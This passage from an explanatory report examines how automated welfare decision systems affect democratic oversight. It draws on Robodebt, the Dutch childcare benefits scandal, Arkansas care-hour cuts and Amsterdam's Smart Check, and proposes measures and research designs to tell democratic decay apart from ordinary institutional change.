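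Money does not seem to explain this. Turnout did not rise among people who found a job, even though they kept the payment on top of their wages. It rose among those who stayed unemployed, who received about as much as before but no longer had to satisfy an official to get it. Hirvonen and colleagues advise caution about this comparison because the payment could have affected who found work. The payment may also have improved people's health or their trust in others, and the experiment can't fully separate these effects.

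The Finnish result concerns an ordinary bureaucracy applying a rule much like "actively seeking work". It suggests that benefit offices were discouraging some people from voting even before anyone assigned risk scores. Automation could make this worse if software requires eight job applications a month and nobody can explain a refusal. It could also help by paying eligible people automatically and sparing them humiliating interviews. American research associates impersonal but visible payments such as Social Security with greater political involvement, so the lack of human contact may not be what discourages people.

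Policy feedback also varies between countries. MPSA's *How Do Experiences with Government Programs Shape Political and Civic Engagement?* reports that in Canada, impersonal payments had little or no effect, and intrusive means-tested programmes did not show the negative effects reported in the United States. One suggested reason is that Canadian recipients have fewer bad experiences with their case managers. If so, how recipients are treated may matter more than the type of programme.

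No known study tests whether automated decisions change how often people vote. LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026) summarises the nearest evidence. Researchers in Munich and Vienna found that people who see AI as replacing human labour become less satisfied with democracy and take less part in debates about future technology. Holding that belief is very different from receiving an unexplained refusal from an agency. A direct test would need an agency to automate decisions in randomly chosen offices while keeping the refusal rate the same in every office. Otherwise researchers could not separate the effect of automation from the effect of losing money.

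### The cycle of resignation and self-protection

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how citizens and officials might lower each other's expectations. In its scenario, a welfare state's agencies use AI agents to assess claims, and citizens use their own agents to apply. An early and possibly mistaken "high risk" label spreads between agencies, which treat one another's agreement as confirmation even though they rely on similar data and models. Citizens and officials then react in ways that make any mistake harder to correct.

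Darius and colleagues call the scenario forward-looking but base it on existing systems, above all SyRI, which Dutch authorities used to combine records and flag people for possible benefit fraud, tax evasion or breaches of labour law. The evidence for the scenario's steps varies a lot.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Software directs suspicion at disadvantaged groups | Observed: the authorities used SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods |
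| Other agencies adopt a risk label without knowing its basis | Partly observed: SyRI's labels could pass between agencies, but their effect on later decisions is less clear |
| People who are affected feel powerless and distrust the authorities | Observed in accounts of SyRI |
| They make fewer claims and complaints for fear of further scrutiny | Hypothesised |
| The agency mistakes fewer claims for less need and cuts its budget | Hypothesised |
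| Officials treat agreement with earlier results as proof of fairness | Hypothesised |
| Officials defend the system because admitting failure is expensive | Hypothesised from their incentives |
| Citizens and officials stop debating what would justify a decision | Hypothesised |

The step from fewer claims to smaller budgets is probably the most original part, and an agency could check it by surveying households for people who are eligible but don't claim. The steps about officials are also plausible, because an agency that admits a fault may have to pay for audits, retrain its staff and suspend the system, which gives managers an incentive to call critics disruptive. But Darius and colleagues argue from these incentives and do not measure whether officials now give fewer reasons than before. Officials can also become more careful, as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspected of Dutch civil servants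 after the childcare benefits scandal.

SyRI fits the beginning of the cycle much better than the end. People organised against SyRI, demanded its abolition and took the government to court. Darius and colleagues regard such movements as the best correction, because individual complaints rarely change a whole system. But the Dutch campaign does not prove that people usually resist, because a system that people quietly tolerate may never attract a lawsuit or a study.

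### When distrust is a good sign

If trust in a benefit agency fell after it introduced a fraud score, the fall could be a sign of democratic decay, but it could equally show that oversight was working. If journalists revealed that the score wrongly flagged thousands of honest people, stable trust would be more worrying than a fall, because citizens who trusted the agency less would have learned something true, and some of them would complain or ask their representatives to act.

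Greater acceptance can also be good or bad. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) reports an experiment in which 181 people encountered policy decisions that went against their preferences. An AI interviewer had collected other people's experiences of the issues, and participants who explored these in an interactive display rated the decisions as more legitimate. This is a promising use of AI, because democracies need people to accept fair decisions that go against them. But a similar display could persuade someone whose benefits an agency had wrongly stopped to accept a mistake she should appeal.

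Trust is also slow to respond to what agencies say about their software. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) summarises a 2023 Belgian experiment in which general information about ethical AI hardly changed citizens' trust. Their existing views of government, AI and privacy predicted it better. But the American welfare experiment suggests that people do consider performance when told how many additional errors a system makes. Measuring whether people trust accurate systems more than inaccurate ones would therefore be more useful than measuring their overall level of trust.

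Changes in behaviour need to be interpreted with the same care. In the earlier example of an agency whose 30,000 errors led to 1,500 justified appeals, that number would fall to 750 if the agency halved its errors, or if it made just as many but people became half as likely to appeal. The agency can distinguish improvement from resignation by checking a random sample of decisions and finding out how many of the people it wrongly refused appealed.

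## What happened when automated government went wrong?

Australians who appealed against debts raised under the Robodebt scheme often won. The welfare department cancelled their debts but kept using the same method on everyone else.

Robodebt is one of four cases in which official reports and court judgments help to trace who approved a system, who noticed the problem and who stopped it. All four became public, so they are poor evidence of how often automation goes wrong. But they help to separate two reasons oversight fails. Sometimes nobody outside the agency can find out what the software is doing, and sometimes officials know enough to stop it but keep using it.

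### Robodebt

In June 2014, Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, drew up a plan to find overpayments by comparing the earnings people had reported with tax office records. The minister for social services put the plan forward in the 2015 budget, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a later public inquiry. The scheme began that year and covered benefits paid as far back as 2010–11.

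The tax office knew what a person had earned in a year, but benefits depended on what that person earned in each fortnight. The department estimated the fortnightly figure by spreading annual income evenly across the year, a method called income averaging. Suppose a cook earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses her job when the restaurant closes. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no earnings. The software divides her annual income of A$26,000 by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those when she had no job.

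Suppose also that the benefit is A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150. With no earnings, the cook is entitled to the full A$550, but with earnings of A$1,000 she would be entitled to A$125. The software calculates that the department overpaid her by A$425 in each of 13 fortnights, and she gets a bill for A$5,525 that she doesn't owe. Averaging works for people who earn the same amount all year, but people who need benefits for part of a year almost never have such steady earnings.

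Before Robodebt, the department sometimes used averages, but its officials usually checked with employers first. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. This saved the department so much work that it went from about 20,000 reviews a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, asked for legal advice before the scheme started. In November 2014, government lawyers told it that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to the Department of Human Services at the time, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. By the end of 2016, recipients and journalists were criticising the scheme heavily. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and recommended clearer letters and better service,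 but did not decide whether averaging was lawful.

On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, gave the first of five decisions explaining why such debts were unlawful. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* records a minister's later statement that the tribunal had ruled against averaging in at least 424 cases.

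These rulings changed very little because the tribunal's first tier, where Carney sat, did not publish its decisions, and the department never appealed to the second tier, where the cases would have become public. An appeal could have ended the whole scheme, while the department lost only one debt with each first-tier defeat. The Royal Commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", *The Canberra Times* reported in *Like reading your own obituary*.

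The department had avoided a public test of the scheme in court until a legal aid office brought a Federal Court case for Deanna Amato, one of the recipients. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful and announced that it would stop raising debts from averages alone. By then the scheme had run for more than four years, and the first legal advice against it was five years old.

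By then the department had claimed A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It had collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reported. News stories sometimes confuse the two amounts.

The government settled a class action in 2020 by agreeing to refund or cancel debts and to pay A$112 million in compensation. Its opponents won an election in May 2022 and set up the Royal Commission that August. In its July 2023 report, the commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It made 57 recommendations, including measures to stop officials from ignoring tribunal rulings and, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*, a body with the power to monitor automated decisions.

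The inquiry also uncovered evidence that the recipients' lawyers did not have when they settled, so the lawyers reopened the case. On 23 June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The dispute is not quite over, because in August the company that had funded the class action went to an appeals court over its own payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

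Anyone who knew the formula could check it with a calculator, and many people worked out what was wrong, so complexity can't explain why oversight failed here. Officials kept the 2014 legal advice from the public, along with the number of times the tribunal had already rejected the method. They could have hidden both even if a thousand caseworkers had calculated the debts by hand. Software mattered mostly because it let the department repeat the mistake hundreds of thousands of times without an official looking at a payslip.

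### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority helps about 583,000 households pay for childcare. For years it demanded large repayments from parents who had made small mistakes, and treated many of them as fraudsters. Parliament, ministers, judges and tax officials caused most of the harm without the help of an algorithm, although one did play a part and press accounts often blame it.

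Parliament authorised the system when it passed a law on means-tested benefits that took effect in 2005. The Council of State, which advises the government on bills and is also the highest court for benefits disputes, had recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases. According to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, the cabinet refused, arguing that the tax authority had so many benefits to pay that it had to operate like a machine, and that exceptions would get in the way.

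The law did not say that a parent should lose her whole benefit over a small mistake. In 2009 the tax authority asked the government's lawyer whether it could reduce a parent's benefit to zero if she hadn't paid her own share of the childcare costs. He thought the authority could lower the benefit instead and should judge each case individually, but he called reducing it to zero "arguable", and the authority chose to do that.

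Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year, the benefit covers €9,000, and the mother pays only €600 of the remaining €1,000. In 2014 tax officials suggested reclaiming only the missing contribution in such cases, here €400. Under the "all or nothing" approach, the authority reclaimed the full €9,000, although the childcare centre had already received the money. A missing signature could have the same result. Poorer parents received higher benefits, so they also faced the largest repayment demands.

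If officials judged that a parent had acted with malice or gross negligence, she could not get a repayment plan based on her income. She had to repay the €9,000 in 24 instalments of €375, and the authority could seize her car or force the sale of her home if she missed payments. Officials made this judgment about some 25,000 to 35,000 people between 2012 and 2019. A later check of a random sample found it unjustified by present standards in 94% of cases.

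The strict approach became harder to change once judges had accepted it. In late 2012 the responsible minister, Frans Weekers, wanted one group of parents to pay only the contributions they had missed. Then the Council of State upheld full repayment. His officials told him he no longer had a legal alternative, and he gave in. The tax authority had itself sought the courts' approval for its interpretation, and later cited the rulings as a reason it could not be more lenient.

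Pressure to find fraud increased in 2013 after it emerged that a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to obtain benefits. The tax authority received €25 million for extra checks, which it had to earn back every year by reducing incorrect payments. When investigators suspected a childcare organisation, the authority often stopped payments to all the parents who used it before examining any of them individually. Senior officials assumed, without data to support the figure, that about 80% of these parents were in the wrong.

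The algorithm came into use the same year. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report by the data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) on the use of applicants' nationality, describes a model trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model gave each new application a score between 0 and 1, using several dozen indicators such as the distance between home and childcare. Staff then checked the applications with the highest scores. They could delay payment and ask the applicant for documents, but they couldn't see why the model had given the application a high score.

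From at least March 2016 until October 2018, the tax authority's model used whether an applicant was Dutch as one indicator. Being foreign raised the score, but could not produce a high one on its own. The data protection authority found the use of this indicator unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority says it had used the indicator since 2013, but it kept no records of how it trained the model before March 2016, so the regulator could not verify this.

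| Part of the scandal | Effect on parents | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| The 2005 law | Officials had no hardship clause to use | Cabinet and parliament |
| "All or nothing" | A small mistake could cost a year's benefit | Tax authority, ministers and the Council of State |
| Group investigations | Whole groups lost payments before anyone checked them individually | Tax authority |
| Risk model | Foreign applicants were more likely to face extra checks | Tax authority |
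| Missing information | Parents waited longer for help | Officials and ministers |

Neither inquiry measured how much of the harm came from the model and how much from the "all or nothing" approach, and the parliamentary inquiry's remit excluded risk profiles that used nationality. But their separate roles are fairly clear. The model influenced which parents officials checked, and the "all or nothing" approach determined how much a parent had to repay for a mistake. The authority would still have stopped payments to whole groups and demanded a year's benefit for a missing signature if it had never used the model. With a less strict approach, the model would still have discriminated, but a parent it selected would have faced a delay and perhaps a small repayment.

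Some officials recognised the harm early. In August 2013 civil servants at the social affairs ministry reported that full repayment was a very severe penalty for parents who hadn't known the rules. In March 2017 a technical coordinator at the tax authority advised compensating one group of parents, but her managers rejected the advice. The National Ombudsman published a critical report in August 2017, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept investigating.

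Parliament asked questions too, but the answers were often incomplete or wrong. Less than a month after the Ombudsman's report, Eric Wiebes, who had succeeded Weekers, told members of parliament that there was no evidence of unnecessary suffering. He later testified that this answer was "idiotic". Nobody had told him about the coordinator's memo, and parliament received the full text only in autumn 2020. In July 2017 the tax authority also wrongly told the data protection regulator that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. It did not correct this until April 2019.

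The Council of State abandoned its earlier interpretation in October 2019. A few weeks later parliament forced the government to suspend compulsory debt collection. Proportionate repayments replaced "all or nothing" on 25 December, ten years after the tax authority had chosen the strict option. The nationality indicator disappeared in 2018 because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict mistakes, not because a court or regulator removed it.

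The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021, after promising affected families at least €30,000 each (DutchNews.nl, 2021). The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for how it handled applicants' nationality (IAPP, *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*). However, the regulator wrote in its annual report for 2023 that "very little has changed" in the government's use of algorithms (DutchNews.nl, *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data*, 2024).

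The finance ministry paid compensation to at least 20,000 parents who were not victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), which relays a report by the newspaper NRC. That figure comes from unnamed sources and internal documents, so it is less certain than those from the two inquiries.

Opacity affected the two parts of the scandal very differently. Parents and regulators could not see the nationality indicator, and the tax authority denied using it when the data protection authority first asked. But lawyers openly argued about the "all or nothing" rule in court, and judges who understood it approved it.

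### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas pays carers to help disabled people on low incomes wash, dress and eat at home. Nurses used to decide how many hours of help each person needed. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services replaced their judgement with an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to a long questionnaire and gave each group a fixed number of hours.

People noticed when their hours of help fell. In a 2018 investigation, The Verge reported that Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of help a week to 32. The plaintiffs in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (Arkansas Supreme Court, 2017) said they had lost 43% of their hours on average.

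A cut of that size doesn't prove that the software made a mistake, because the nurses might have been generous or the state might have wanted to spend less. To tell an error from a policy, someone had to compare the software with the method it was supposed to follow. Neither the nurses nor their clients could do this, but lawyers could demand documents and question the algorithm's designer under oath.

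According to the Verge, the litigation revealed that a supplier had installed a version of the algorithm that ignored problems caused by diabetes. The software also mishandled cerebral palsy, giving hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. The supplier's president said that, as far as the company knew, it had been doing things right. The department had not found either mistake.

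An ordinary appeal could easily have missed these errors as well. A hearing officer might have confirmed that the nurse recorded Dobbs's answers correctly and that the software put her in a particular group, without noticing that the software handled her condition incorrectly. The lawyers found the errors because they examined the whole system instead of one person's file.

The courts stopped the algorithm for a different reason. The people who sued argued that the department had not properly told the public about the change before adopting it. A state judge temporarily blocked the new rule, and the Supreme Court upheld that order in November 2017. In May 2018, more than two years after the algorithm started cutting hours, the judge barred the department from using it at all. The department tried to revive it with an emergency rule, but the judge blocked that too. The department switched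 to another assessment method in 2019.

Proper consultation would have given disabled people a chance to object to losing their nurses' judgement. It probably wouldn't have revealed the coding errors, which were not in the published rule. Tests on invented clients with common conditions would have been a better way to find them.

Opacity contributed more to the failure here than in Australia, because the people who lost care could not have found the errors themselves. But the algorithm applied fixed rules that an expert could follow, so the problem went away once lawyers got access to it. Officials share the blame because they relied on a supplier's software without checking it, although there is no sign that they knew about the errors and hid them.

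### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam wanted to avoid another scandal like the one at the tax authority. From 2021 the city developed Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications for closer investigation before it paid anything, and described the model in the public algorithm register. Analysts trained it on past cases, using 15 pieces of information about each application, and an employee examined the applications it selected.

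The city tested Smart Check for bias before using it. The first version wrongly selected too many people without Dutch nationality, so analysts changed how much each past case counted in its training. The results improved enough for the city to try the model on real applications in 2023.

The revised model made different mistakes. It wrongly selected too many women and too many Dutch nationals, according to MIT Technology Review, which investigated the project with Lighthouse Reports and *Trouw*. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding problems. The Pulitzer Center, which published an account of the investigation, reports that the city found the system neither fair nor effective. The city abandoned it that November, after a pilot of a few months.

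The tests and the pilot probably gave different results partly because past cases are an imperfect guide to new applicants. The city had records of mistakes and fraud only for people its caseworkers had chosen to investigate, so a model that looked fair on those records could behave differently with everyone else. The bias estimates may also have been unreliable, because a short pilot includes few people from some groups.

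Before the pilot, members of the city's Participation Council, which represents people on benefits, opposed the whole idea of scoring applicants for suspicion. The city listened to them but went ahead. It changed its mind because of the results of its own test. When journalists asked for records, the city released several versions of the model and data on how it had evaluated applicants, so outsiders could check that decision too.

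This was the most open of the four projects, but someone could study the model's design, including all 15 pieces of information, without learning that it would be unfair to women. To find that out, the city had to compare the model's selections with what investigators later found.

Abandoning Smart Check did not show that the old method was fair. Caseworkers still have to choose whom to investigate, and their choices may also be biased, in ways nobody has measured as carefully.

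### Who corrected what, and when

The Dutch case takes up two rows in this table because the repayment rule and the nationality indicator ended separately.

| Case | Who approved it | Early warning | What ended it | How long it lasted | Role of opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Australian government, in the 2015 budget | Legal advice, 2014 | A Federal Court case | Over 4 years | Small: the formula was simple, but officials did not disclose the legal problems |
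| Dutch "all or nothing" rule | Tax authority, with later approval from judges | Officials' advice, 2012 | A new court ruling and pressure from parliament | 10 years | Small: judges knew the rule |
| Dutch nationality indicator | Tax authority | Complaints to the regulator, 2017 | Retraining of the model | At least 2½ years | Large: outsiders could not see it |
| Arkansas care hours | State human services department | Clients who lost hours, 2016 | A state court | Over 2 years | Medium: lawyers needed access to find the errors |
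| Amsterdam's Smart Check | City government | The city's own tests | The city government | A few months | Small: the city measured the results |

The two largest failures, Robodebt and the Dutch repayments, involved rules simple enough to explain in a paragraph. This is evidence against the hypothesis that oversight fails mainly because nobody can understand the software. In both countries, people understood the problem years before anyone with enough power acted on it.

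Complex software would probably have made matters worse, though. Carney needed only simple arithmetic and the text of the law to show that averaging was wrong. If the Australian department had used a learned model to estimate each person's fortnightly earnings instead of dividing by 26, he would also have needed the model's error rate, which only the department would have had the data to calculate. Officials who were willing to ignore 424 rulings would have found it easier to defend an estimate that no tribunal could reproduce.

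Automation also caused harm unrelated to opacity. In Australia, it removed the officials who would have asked an employer for payslips. In the Netherlands, the cabinet wanted benefits to be processed automatically, so it rejected a clause in the benefits law that would have let officials make exceptions. As a result, a caseworker in 2015 could understand exactly why a mother owed €9,000 and still have no legal way to reduce the debt.

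How long a mistake lasted depended less on when someone noticed it than on whether that person had the power to stop the system. Carney could cancel individual debts but could not end the scheme. The Dutch Ombudsman could only make recommendations. The Council of State could have stopped the "all or nothing" approach in 2012 but approved it instead.

Amsterdam's officials had the test results for Smart Check and the authority to cancel it. They also had less to lose than the Dutch tax authority, because Smart Check was still a pilot. The tax authority had to recover €25 million a year to pay for its extra checks, so admitting that many of the parents were honest would have left its budget short.

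## What evidence would distinguish decay from ordinary institutional change?

The Dutch repayment rule lasted ten years, but ministers and judges had approved it, and parliament helped to end it. To decide whether a case like this is evidence of democratic decay, an observer has to know what else could explain it and what she would expect to find if that explanation were true.

### Three rival explanations

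Suppose the benefit agency introduces a risk score, and over the next three years far fewer claimants win their appeals.

This may be ordinary change. Governments have computerised offices, hired contractors and delegated decisions to specialists for decades, and some of those changes did harm. If this change is ordinary, someone with the authority to approve the score did so openly, and the agency's overseers can still find out what the score does and make the agency stop using it. Fewer claimants may be winning because the agency makes fewer mistakes, or because the new system loses documents, in which case complaints should eventually lead the agency to fix it.

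Another possibility is political decay, in which elected leaders weaken the checks on their power and use AI as one tool among several. Claimants might be losing because the government has appointed loyal tribunal members, cut legal aid or told officials to ignore rulings. This could happen even if the software were very simple. If this is the cause, claimants should also be losing more often in offices that still decide cases by hand, and the decline should have begun when those leaders took office, not when the agency adopted the software.

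Under the four-link hypothesis, or opacity-driven decay, nobody has to intend the decline. Claimants lose because neither they nor the tribunal can find out why the agency refused them. The decline should begin when the agency starts using the system, and it should be worse with an opaque system than with an equally automated one that people can understand. It should happen whichever party governs, and it should at least partly reverse if the agency switches to a system that outsiders can check.

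The explanations can also combine. An agency might buy a scoring system to save money and lose the staff who understood the old process. A later minister might then find that nobody is left to object to an unlawful order. Researchers would do better to estimate how much each explanation contributes to a decline than to look for a single cause.

### Why an independent central bank is not decay

Delegation can take important decisions away from voters without weakening democracy. Under a law passed in 1998, the Bank of England sets British interest rates, which matter more to most households than any benefit score. But the government still chooses the inflation target, and the Bank's governor must write a public letter explaining why whenever inflation strays more than one percentage point from it. The Treasury can give the Bank instructions in an extreme economic emergency, subject to Parliament's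 approval, and Parliament can repeal the law.

Legislatures can take back some powers more easily than others. Changing the European Central Bank's independence would require every EU country to agree to a treaty amendment. That makes it much harder to reverse than the British arrangement, but governments agreed to it openly.

Few voters could follow a central bank's forecasting models, but they can still judge the result, because another public body publishes the inflation rate and anyone can compare it with the target. A benefit agency's fraud score usually has no such target. The legislature could set one, for example by allowing the agency to flag no more than 1% of honest claimants and asking an independent auditor to measure the rate. Delegating decisions to the score would then be more like delegating them to a central bank, even if nobody could explain individual scores.

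### Indicators for the kind of change

An observer also has to establish what kind of change took place. Rocco and Thurston (2013), in *From metaphors to measures*, complained that scholars had described drift, conversion and layering without clear empirical indicators to tell them apart. They proposed observable indicators for several mechanisms of gradual change and checked them against existing research on political economy. Such indicators are useful because a researcher can look for them and fail to find them.

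The same approach can work in a benefit office if researchers have records from before and after the office started using the software. The indicators below are adapted for that setting.

| Mode | What researchers should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement in practice | Officials sign decisions but approve recommendations that testers have deliberately made wrong | Officials reject most of the planted errors |
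| Layering | A software check begins on a known date, and officials still assess each claim as thoroughly as before | Officials stop making their own assessments |
| Drift | The tribunal's rules and staff stay the same while its caseload grows, and lawmakers reject or ignore proposals to expand it | The tribunal's staff grows with its caseload |
| Conversion | Investigators start using payment records to pick out suspects, under an unchanged legal power | Investigators already used the records this way |

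The best test of whether software has displaced officials' judgment in practice is to plant false recommendations and see whether officials reject them. Approval rates alone are weaker evidence, because an official who approves every recommendation might be working with very accurate software. Testers would have to withdraw the false recommendations before they affected anyone.

An office can also move from one mode of change to another. Officials might spend 20 minutes on each claim when the software check begins and four minutes two years later. By then the software might have taken over the decision, but someone who read only the regulations would still see layering.

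None of these modes is necessarily bad for democracy. Layering, for example, includes adding a software check that finds and pays claimants who were wrongly refused. After identifying the kind of change, researchers still have to measure whether people can oversee the agency.

### Six measures

The measures below come from the chain of democratic control. Each is much more useful with a figure from before the system arrived.

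| Measure | Ordinary change | Political decay | Opacity-driven decay | Where data exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authorisation | A public law or rule sets the system's task | Leaders bypass the law or remove its safeguards | The law is valid, but lawmakers can't say what the system decides | Statutes, consultations and contracts |
| Recoverable reasons | Experts can trace as many decisions as before | Officials refuse experts access | Experts fail even with full access | Occasional audits and court cases |
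| Share of errors corrected | Steady or rising | Falls with or without the system | Falls mainly where the system is opaque | Appeal statistics, with random samples in a few programmes |
| Legislators' access to information | Answers are as complete as before | Ministers withhold answers on many subjects | Officials try to answer but can't explain the system | Parliamentary questions and committee records |
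| Staff able to run the service without the system | The agency keeps enough staff or has another workable system | Leaders remove staff who object | Nobody left can do or check the work | Staffing figures, but few practical tests |
| Actual reversals | Orders to change the system take effect | Leaders defy the orders | Officials try to comply but can't | Judgments, audit reports and registers |

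Legal authorisation is the easiest evidence to check and probably the least informative, because leaders who weaken democracy often do it through valid laws. Researchers should also check what lawmakers discussed, because a law that permits "automated means" doesn't show that anyone considered how many honest claimants the agency would flag.

An auditor could measure recoverable reasons by drawing 200 refusals at random and asking experts to find the facts and legal ground behind each one. Suppose outsiders can explain 40 of the refusals, and experts with full access to the agency's records can explain 180. Most of the problem would then be secrecy, which the agency could end. If experts with full access can explain only 60, the main problem is in the agency's software or records. The auditor should run the same test on refusals from before the agency adopted the software, since officials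 didn't always record their reasons either.

Auditors need random samples as well as appeal statistics to measure the share of errors that get corrected. American states already check random samples of food stamp cases for errors. They could also follow the people in those samples who were wrongly refused and count how many got the decision changed within a year.

Counting answers to parliamentary questions can make legislators' access to information look better than it is. In 2017, a Dutch minister gave parliament a wrong assurance that would have counted as an answer. Researchers therefore have to compare answers with documents that emerge later, which takes years.

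An agency could test its staff by switching the software off for a day. If they decided 500 claims instead of the usual 5,000, that wouldn't necessarily be alarming, since few agencies could return to paper overnight. It would be more alarming if the staff could no longer decide a difficult claim correctly, however long they had.

Reversals are the most direct evidence of who holds power, because they show whether an overseer's decision changes what the agency does. The share of overseers' orders that take effect, and how quickly, is a better measure than the number of reversals, since a system may have no reversals only because nobody has objected to it. Counting retired systems isn't a good substitute, because an agency may retire a tool only because it has bought a newer version.

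### How much should one finding count?

A finding helps to distinguish decay from ordinary change only if it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose an auditor discovers that a benefit agency can't reconstruct the reasons for most of its refusals. Badly run offices can lose records without any democratic decay, so suppose the finding has a probability of 0.6 under decay and 0.2 under ordinary change. It would then triple the odds of decay relative to ordinary change.

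After this finding, an observer who started with a 20% probability of decay, or odds of one to four, should have odds of three to four, or a probability of about 43%, not 75%. If the auditor had found the reasons intact, the observer's odds should have halved to one to eight, or about 11%, because that result has a probability of 0.4 under decay and 0.8 under ordinary change.

An agency's adoption of AI doesn't by itself favour either democratic decay or ordinary change as the explanation. If 90% of agencies would adopt AI whether or not democracy was decaying, the likelihood ratio is one, and adoption doesn't change the odds of decay. The 3,611 AI uses that American agencies reported for 2025 are therefore not evidence of decay by themselves.

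Several findings can be stronger evidence than one, but only if they are reasonably independent. Two independent findings that each favour decay by three to one would raise the observer's odds from one to four to nine to four, or about 69%. But a single restrictive contract might prevent both the agency from reconstructing its reasons and the minister from answering questions about them, so those two failures would not be independent evidence. An observer who treated all six measures as independent, with a ratio of three for each, would multiply them to get 729 to one and be far too confident.

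Nobody knows the actual probabilities, though researchers could estimate them by studying ordinary computer projects as carefully as they study scandals. Until then, the numbers at least make it easier to see where people disagree. Someone who thinks poorly of human offices, as Perlman seems to, might say that half of ordinary agencies couldn't reconstruct their reasons either. The ratio would then fall from three to 1.2, and the same audit would barely help distinguish decay from ordinary change.

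### Comparing offices before and after

The benefit agency could learn more by introducing the score in some regional offices before others. Auditors could draw a random sample of decisions from every office before any of them uses the score, and again two years later, when only the first group is using it. Each time, they would identify the wrong decisions and count how many the agency or the tribunal later corrected.

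| | Errors corrected before | Errors corrected after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices with the new system | 30% | 12% | −18 points |
| Offices still waiting | 30% | 26% | −4 points |
| Estimated effect of the system | | | −14 points |

The share of errors that the waiting offices corrected also fell by four points, perhaps because legal aid became scarcer everywhere. Subtracting that fall leaves an estimated effect of minus 14 points. For every 1,000 wrong decisions, about 140 people don't get a correction they would otherwise have got.

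This calculation assumes that without the system both groups would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can observe that directly, but it is more plausible if the two groups had changed at similar rates for several years beforehand, and less so if managers sent the software first to the offices with the worst staff shortages, which might have got worse anyway. The agency could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which offices get the software first, with enough offices that one unusual city can't produce the whole result.

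Other events can still distort the comparison. Experienced caseworkers might leave before the software arrives because they expect to lose their jobs, which would distort the "before" figure. If all the offices share a tribunal, many appeals from the first group could delay everyone else's, so the comparison would understate the harm. A legal aid centre might close in the same region in the same month, and its effects could be mistaken for the software's. Later in the rollout, researchers also have to avoid comparing offices that have just received the system with those that already had it, since its effects on the earlier offices may still be growing.

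The share of errors corrected can also fall while claimants become better off. Suppose an office used to make 1,000 errors and correct 300 of them (30%), leaving 700. The software prevents most of the obvious mistakes, so the office now makes 400 errors and corrects 48 (12%), leaving 352. The errors the software doesn't prevent may be harder to spot, which would explain the lower share without any change in oversight. Auditors should report the number of uncorrected errors as well as the share corrected.

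Even a perfect estimate of minus 14 points would measure the effect of the whole system, including any staff cuts that came with it. To isolate the effect of opacity, the agency would need a third group of offices with equally accurate software, the same staffing and a readable record of the reasons for each decision. If the share of errors corrected in those offices fell from 30% to 25%, automation with readable reasons would account for about one point of the 14-point effect and opacity for the other 13. If the share also fell to 12% in those offices, opacity would not be the cause.

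The agency could also check whether the fall was similar in regions that support different parties. A much larger fall in opposition regions would be a reason to investigate political decay, though poverty or differences in local legal advice could also cause such a gap.

### What national democracy scores can show

Most research on democratic decline compares countries. The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project collects judgements from more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines measures of election quality, political freedoms, checks on the executive and the rule of law. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) counted 44 countries that were becoming less democratic in 2025 and 18 that were becoming more democratic.

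The size of the decline depends on whether countries are weighted by population. Nord and colleagues found that the average country's democracy score had fallen 10% from its 2012 peak, to about its 1995 level. When they weighted countries by population, the average had fallen 30% from its 2003 peak, to its 1978 level.

In the United States, V-Dem's measure of the legislature's power to constrain the executive lost a third of its value in 2025 and reached its lowest level in more than 100 years. V-Dem's electoral measures stayed stable. Nord and colleagues describe a rapid concentration of power in the presidency, and a sudden fall in a new president's first year fits political decay much better than the gradual effects of opaque software. Federal agencies also reported far more AI use in 2025 than in 2024, so a chart of the two trends would be easy to mistake for evidence that AI weakens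 Congress.

Denmark drafts laws so that computers can apply them, and it is among the three countries with the highest scores, so a country can automate extensively and still score high. Automation may still have done harm there, because a benefit office could lose much of its accountability without much changing a national index that also covers elections, the press and the courts.

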